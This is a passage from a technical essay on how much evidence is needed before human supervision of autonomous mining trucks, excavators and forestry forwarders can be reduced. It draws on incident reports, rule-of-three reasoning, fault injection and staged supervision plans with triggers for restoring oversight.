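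Operating hours count as evidence only if they resemble the work ahead. Three thousand hours on dry ground are poor evidence that a machine will be safe on snow. Supervision can also hide failures. If a supervisor stops a crane just before it hits someone, the log shows no accident, so engineers have to count the case as a dangerous failure. When they can't tell whether the machine would have caused harm, they can replay the recorded scene in a simulator without the supervisor's command.

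If the 5,684 mining trucks in GlobalData's count each ran 5,000 hours a year, together they could collect three million hours in less than six weeks. But those trucks come from several makers, run different software on different roads, and may include some that still have drivers. Their combined hours therefore provide little evidence about one new model and none about a forwarder.

### Evidence that can stand in for hours

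A simulator can run millions of hours on enough computers and repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without hurting anyone. But it contains only the physics and human behaviour that its developers put in, which is why the boulder-digging program of Grütter and colleagues did much better in simulation than on the real excavator. Simulation is useful for repeating old tests after a software change, but engineers should not add simulated hours to *T*.

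In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults, such as by unplugging a camera, adding two degrees to a crane sensor or delaying a message by a second, and check whether the machine detects the problem and reaches a safe state. A version of the rule of three applies too. If the machine handles all *n* injected faults, it would probably mishandle fewer than 3/*n* of them in the long run. Suppose it handles 300 out of 300, and faults of these kinds occur once per 1,000 hours according to its records. It should then mishandle a fault less than once per 100,000 hours. Engineers would need to observe 300,000 failure-free hours to support the same figure directly. However, the tests cover only faults that somebody thought of, and the calculation assumes that the engineers injected them in realistic proportions.

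Near misses are more common than injuries, so a few months may be enough to show a trend. It is harder to estimate an injury rate from that trend, because the ratio of injuries to near misses varies from site to site. People also fail to report many near misses. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes a driver in Western Australia who crossed an intersection less than 10 metres from an autonomous truck. The truck braked in time. The driver neither stopped nor reported the event, which was discovered in replays. Automatic logs therefore give a better count than reports, and a fall in reported near misses may only mean that people have stopped reporting them.

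A separately proven safety layer can save the most time, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose the planning software gives a dangerous command less than once per 1,000 hours, and the safety layer misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those commands. Together they would fail dangerously less than once per million hours. Engineers could support these two figures with 3,000 hours of operation and 3,000 tests with a dummy in the machine's path, which would take 60 days at 50 tests a day.

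The multiplication is valid only if the planner and the safety layer fail independently, so they cannot share a computer as they do in ADAPT. Stopping also has to make the machine safe, and on a wet road it may not. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe an autonomous truck that lost its grip on a freshly watered road and drifted out of its lane. It braked heavily, slid about 20 metres and stopped some 4 metres outside the lane.

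A *safety case* combines such evidence in a written argument that a particular machine is safe enough for particular work at a particular site. A case for leaving a forwarder's crane without continuous supervision might make four claims: nobody can enter the crane's reach undetected, the crane stops before it touches anyone who enters, the stopped crane stays safe, and a supervisor responds before it becomes unsafe. Each claim needs its own evidence and a list of assumptions, so a reviewer can see where the evidence is weak.

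The company seeking approval usually writes the safety case, and even a persuasive case can contain a false assumption, so an independent reviewer should try to refute it. In December 2019, for example, someone at a Western Australian mine boarded a truck that could still drive off. Until then, it would have seemed safe to assume that nobody there would do this.

### Collisions and near misses at mines

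Mines have the longest record of driverless operation. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) dates the first commercial driverless haul trucks to 2008, in Chile and Australia. By 2022 there were 1,070 worldwide, 706 of them in Australia. The two researchers searched internationally for incident reports but found detailed ones only in Australia.

Western Australia's regulator published 53 summaries of incidents with autonomous haul trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues analysed them and found that the most common type began when a manned vehicle entered the path reserved for an autonomous truck. This happened in 18 cases, seven of which ended in a collision. Ten incidents involved a loss of traction on wet roads.

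The incident of December 2019 began when a trailer that provided wireless coverage at a mine failed. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mining safety department, gives the sequence:

1. Two autonomous trucks stopped. Staff believed that the trucks had lost communication and could not resume by themselves.
2. The trucks were in fact still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communication, and the system kept a "safety bubble" around those vehicles.
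3. Two operators went to drive the trucks away by hand. Meanwhile, staff deactivated the other vehicles in the area.
4. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared. Both trucks sounded their horns twice and moved off to continue their last command.
5. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The automatic stop had worked, but the conditions for restarting were at fault. The trucks were in "exception mode", from which they could resume without a person's permission. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not check them, and the trucks could not detect someone about to board. DMIRS suggests that earlier communication faults may have made staff less alert to the danger. It told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck, make those states recognisable on the ground,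 assess the risk of letting staff override safety controls, and consider moving stopped trucks by remote control.

Other machines have moved unexpectedly after losing communication. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a reversing truck stopped when its Wi-Fi link failed. After the link returned, the truck detected a parked autonomous truck behind it and stayed still, but then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue insisted that the autonomous system had not failed, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous truck collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek*. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think that communication between the truck and the control room must have failed in some way.

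Mining Monthly reports that an excavator operator at Goonyella, a coal mine in Queensland, had lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab during a communication failure. The link came back while the operator was returning, and a truck reversed into the excavator. A rule that every machine needs a new command from a person after a lost link would address all three cases, if the person first checks who and what is nearby. It would also raise the intervention rate at sites with poor coverage.

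WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision between an autonomous truck and a water cart on a night shift in August 2014. A controller had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The problem was that the intersection was in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of the water cart, coming the other way, had a display for following the truck's path, but did not fully understand where the truck was going and tried to swerve too late. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries.

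The controller had the truck's route, but the driver did not know it. WorkSafe WA attributed the incident to inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. The obvious remedy is to mark each new intersection and tell drivers about it before opening it to the trucks. A screen in the cab is a weak substitute. In another case that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite, a driver nearly hit a truck while looking at such a screen between the front seats.

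Controllers can't feel how slippery a road is, so they depend on people in the pit to tell them when to slow the trucks. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in March 2019, an empty truck travelling at about 14 km/h left its lane and collided with a loaded one travelling at 27 km/h. Nobody was working nearby. BHP blamed a loss of traction after heavy rain, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls while it completed its investigation, Fully Loaded reports.

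### Whether driverless trucks are safer

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that driverless trucks have a markedly lower collision risk than manned ones. They cite Jimblebar, where the overall rate of truck incidents fell by more than 90% during four years that included the change to driverless haulage. They also cite Rio Tinto, which reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its autonomous sites as at its manned ones.

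The study behind the 90% figure, *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), also reports a much smaller difference. Manually driven trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, which is 11% lower. The 90% figure is a fall over time, so it includes the effect of everything else the mine changed in those years. The hourly rates compare the two kinds of truck more directly.

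Even the 11% difference is uncertain. The study's 998 incidents imply roughly 1.1 million truck hours. If the two kinds of truck shared those hours equally and the incidents were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The count also mixes minor and serious incidents. The hazards differed more clearly than the rates did. The most common hazard was driver awareness with manned trucks and road conditions with driverless ones.

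Injuries matter more than incidents, and the best figure for them comes from a manufacturer. Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024) reports more than 8.6 billion tonnes hauled autonomously with no reported injuries. Assuming 220 tonnes per load and half an hour per round trip, that is about 39 million trips and 20 million hours. By the rule of three, this would support an injury rate below about one in 6.5 million hours. The claim depends on complete reporting, and WorkSafe WA does not say whether Caterpillar made the truck that injured the water-cart driver.

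To show that driverless trucks are safer, a company would also have to publish the injury rate of manned trucks on comparable roads. The record so far is good evidence that driverless trucks injure few people at mines arranged for them. It doesn't show how much of that comes from the software and how much from closed areas, controlled traffic and empty cabs. Empty cabs certainly help. In May 2018, an autonomous truck with nobody in the cab slid down a ramp, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side.

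### Empty cabs on building sites in 2026

Bedrock took the operator out of its excavators in August, after a year of supervised work on active sites. Kevin Peterson, its technology chief, has said that the machines moved 65,000 to 70,000 cubic yards of soil on one supervised job, about a tenth of the total. The first sites without operators were in Nevada and Texas. *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) describes the work as clearing soil, rough cutting and filling, and preparing for foundations. At that stage, Bedrock used only new machines that it had fitted out and tested at its headquarters, although it sells the system as a kit for existing machines.

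These excavators check whether they are making progress and contact an on-call supervisor if they get stuck. Site crews still plan access and organise the work around the excavators. Dina (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* that part of the company's new funding will pay for field teams to keep the machines running.

Bedrock puts no physical barriers between its excavators and the rest of the site, according to Move the Needle. If a person comes too close, the excavator stops, waits until the area is clear and resumes without a human restart, as The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* explains. This avoids most of the clearances that ADAPT needed. But it relies on the sensors both to detect the person and to confirm that the person has left. The sensors may miss someone kneeling behind the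 tracks, and the Western Australian trucks similarly moved off when their system no longer registered a reason to wait.

Too little data is public to judge the result. A company spokesperson called remote interventions "rare", but Bedrock does not appear to have published their rate, or its driverless hours, incidents and near misses. The millions of cubic yards in its announcements describe the size of the projects, and The Rundown notes that the share moved by the machines is unknown. Bedrock Robotics' *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World* mentions "tens of thousands of hours in the field", which can't all be driverless work. If ten excavators had each worked 40 hours a week since mid-August without a dangerous failure, they would have about 6,400 hours by early December, enough to support a dangerous failure rate below one in 2,100 hours.

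The Real-X excavator, which Develon built with the Swiss firm Gravis Robotics, works under tighter conditions. The construction company KIBAG uses it to dig a trench 300 metres long, 6 metres wide and 3 metres deep at a former quarry in Tuggen, Switzerland. Nobody sits in the cab or steers it remotely, but a technical supervisor oversees the work. The site is KIBAG's private land, and MHW Magazine notes that the rules for using such machines in public spaces are still unclear.

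KIBAG's site manager called the machine's work "exceptional". Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving* quotes the dealer on a machine "promising a 30% improvement in performance". The 30% figure is a sales claim about trenching, earthworks and truck loading in general, and neither account gives a measured result from Tuggen. The deployment shows that the excavator can dig a real trench without an operator, but it does not yet provide evidence for removing the supervisor.

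### Withdrawing people early or keeping them

The argument for early withdrawal is strongest when the supervisor stands near the machine. A person with an emergency stop may prevent an accident, but is also someone the machine can hit. Let *f* be the number of dangerous failures per hour, *m* the share that a supervisor stops in time, *h*₀ the chance that a remaining failure injures someone when no supervisor is nearby, and *h*₁ the same chance when one is. A nearby supervisor reduces injuries only if

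(1 − *m*)*h*₁ < *h*₀

Suppose there are 100 dangerous failures per million hours, a watching supervisor stops half of them, and standing nearby raises the chance of injury from 1% to 3%.

| Supervision | Failures not stopped | Injuries per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watching | 100 | 1.0 |
| Continuous, beside the machine | 50 | 1.5 |
| Continuous, from a safe distance | 50 | 0.5 |

In this example, the supervisor should move away from the machine but keep watching it. The benefit depends on how well people watch. If the distant supervisor stopped only 15% of failures, about the share of video-only problems that Panfilov's participants noticed, there would still be 0.85 injuries per million hours.

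A collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019 shows how supervision can fail. A trainee under instruction was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station, with video from four cameras on each. Each dozer could make up to 12 passes before the operator had to reconnect with it. A manned excavator moved along the back of the area until it was behind one of the dozers, which struck it. The impact trapped the excavator's driver, who was unhurt, according to Mining Monthly. The mine had a rule that manned machines should keep out of an active dozer's slot, but the rule depended on people following it.

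Mine controllers may also have too much to do. One told a researcher that each controller looked after 25 trucks on average. Another researcher, quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, saw controllers work for up to six hours without a break. Asking them to watch even more closely would do little for safety.

The case for keeping supervision is that some failures are rare and sites change. A few thousand hours without a failure can't rule out one that happens once in 50,000 hours. A building site may have a new road, crew or trench every week, and the water-cart collision began with an intersection that one driver did not expect. Software changes too, and mines put considerable effort into testing updates, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. People may also take more risks once they trust the machine, as the driver who crossed in front of the truck probably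 did.

Withdrawing people also reduces their exposure less than it seems to if they have to keep returning to stopped machines. The two operators in December 2019 were in danger because they had come to recover driverless trucks. An owner should therefore reduce supervision only once the machine can work for long periods without a visit and can be reliably disabled before anyone approaches.

These arguments mostly apply to different situations. On a closed site with a well-tested stop, a person watching adds little. Where people work within reach of the machine and the site keeps changing, supervision is worthwhile even if the supervisor catches only some of the dangers, as long as the supervisor stays out of the machine's path.

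### Reducing supervision in steps

An owner can reduce supervision for one stage at a time. A forwarder might follow these steps, with numbers that serve as examples:

| Step | Supervision | Evidence needed before the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continuous, by a person on site but outside the crane's reach | Working emergency stops, tested on this ground |
| 2 | Continuous, from a control room | Tested radio coverage and camera views, and measured response times |
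| 3 | On call while driving, continuous during crane work | 3,000 driving hours with no dangerous failure that the machine missed, and 300 injected driving faults handled correctly |
| 4 | On call for both, in an area closed to people | The same evidence for crane work, and proven detection of anyone who enters |

The 3,000 hours support only the claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. That may be acceptable in a closed area, where the likely result is a damaged machine. It would be far too high beside a truck with a driver in it, so loading such a truck needs either a separately proven safety layer or a driver who waits out of reach. Irreversible actions, such as felling a tree, should keep their own authorisation at every step. European Union law requires an active supervisory function even at step 4.

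The hours used to justify reducing supervision of one stage of work have to come from that stage. Driving took about 30% of the working time in the Swedish forwarder data of Lundbäck and colleagues, so collecting 3,000 hours of driving would take about 10,000 hours of forwarding. Ten machines, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need six months.

Before step 3, the owner can rehearse on-call supervision. The supervisor keeps watching but steps in only if the machine raises an alert or harm is close. Each time the supervisor steps in without an alert, it reveals a danger that nobody would have noticed at step 3. The rehearsal should include deliberately caused faults, because a month with few faults gives the supervisor little to record.

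Evidence about the crane's hydraulics can still apply when the forwarder moves to a new forest, but evidence about radio coverage, slopes, wet ground and passers-by applies only to the site where it was collected. At each new site, the forwarder should go back to step 2 until the owner has checked these conditions, and to step 1 if the emergency stop depends on a radio link that nobody has tested there.

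The owner should also decide in advance what would bring supervision back:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A dangerous failure that raised no alert | Continuous supervision of that stage on every machine with the same software |
| An update to perception or movement software | Continuous supervision of the affected stages until the machine passes the fault tests again and completes a set number of hours |
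| Rain, snow or dust beyond the tested range | Lower speed and continuous supervision, or a stop if grip or visibility is too poor |
| A new road, crew or machine in the work area | Continuous supervision until someone has updated the map, marked the ground and told the people there |
| A lost radio link | A stop, with no restart until a person has checked the surroundings |
| A jump in near misses | One step back until the owner has found the cause |

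The owner needs to set the number of near misses that triggers a return to closer supervision. If a fleet normally has two per 1,000 hours and nothing has changed, it would have six or more in the next 1,000 hours less than 2% of the time, so six is a reasonable trigger. A site worker should be able to order closer supervision immediately, but reducing supervision should require the agreement of someone who does not gain from the saved labour.

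After a failure, it's fair to restart the count of hours from zero if the fix removed the cause. Otherwise, restarting makes the test meaningless, because a machine that fails on average once per 1,000 hours has a 5% chance of running any 3,000 hours without a failure, and will eventually pass if the count is restarted enough times. If the cause is uncertain, the owner should keep the old hours and the old failure in the count. The forwarder would then need about 4,700 hours in total to support the same limit with one failure, and about 6,300 with two.
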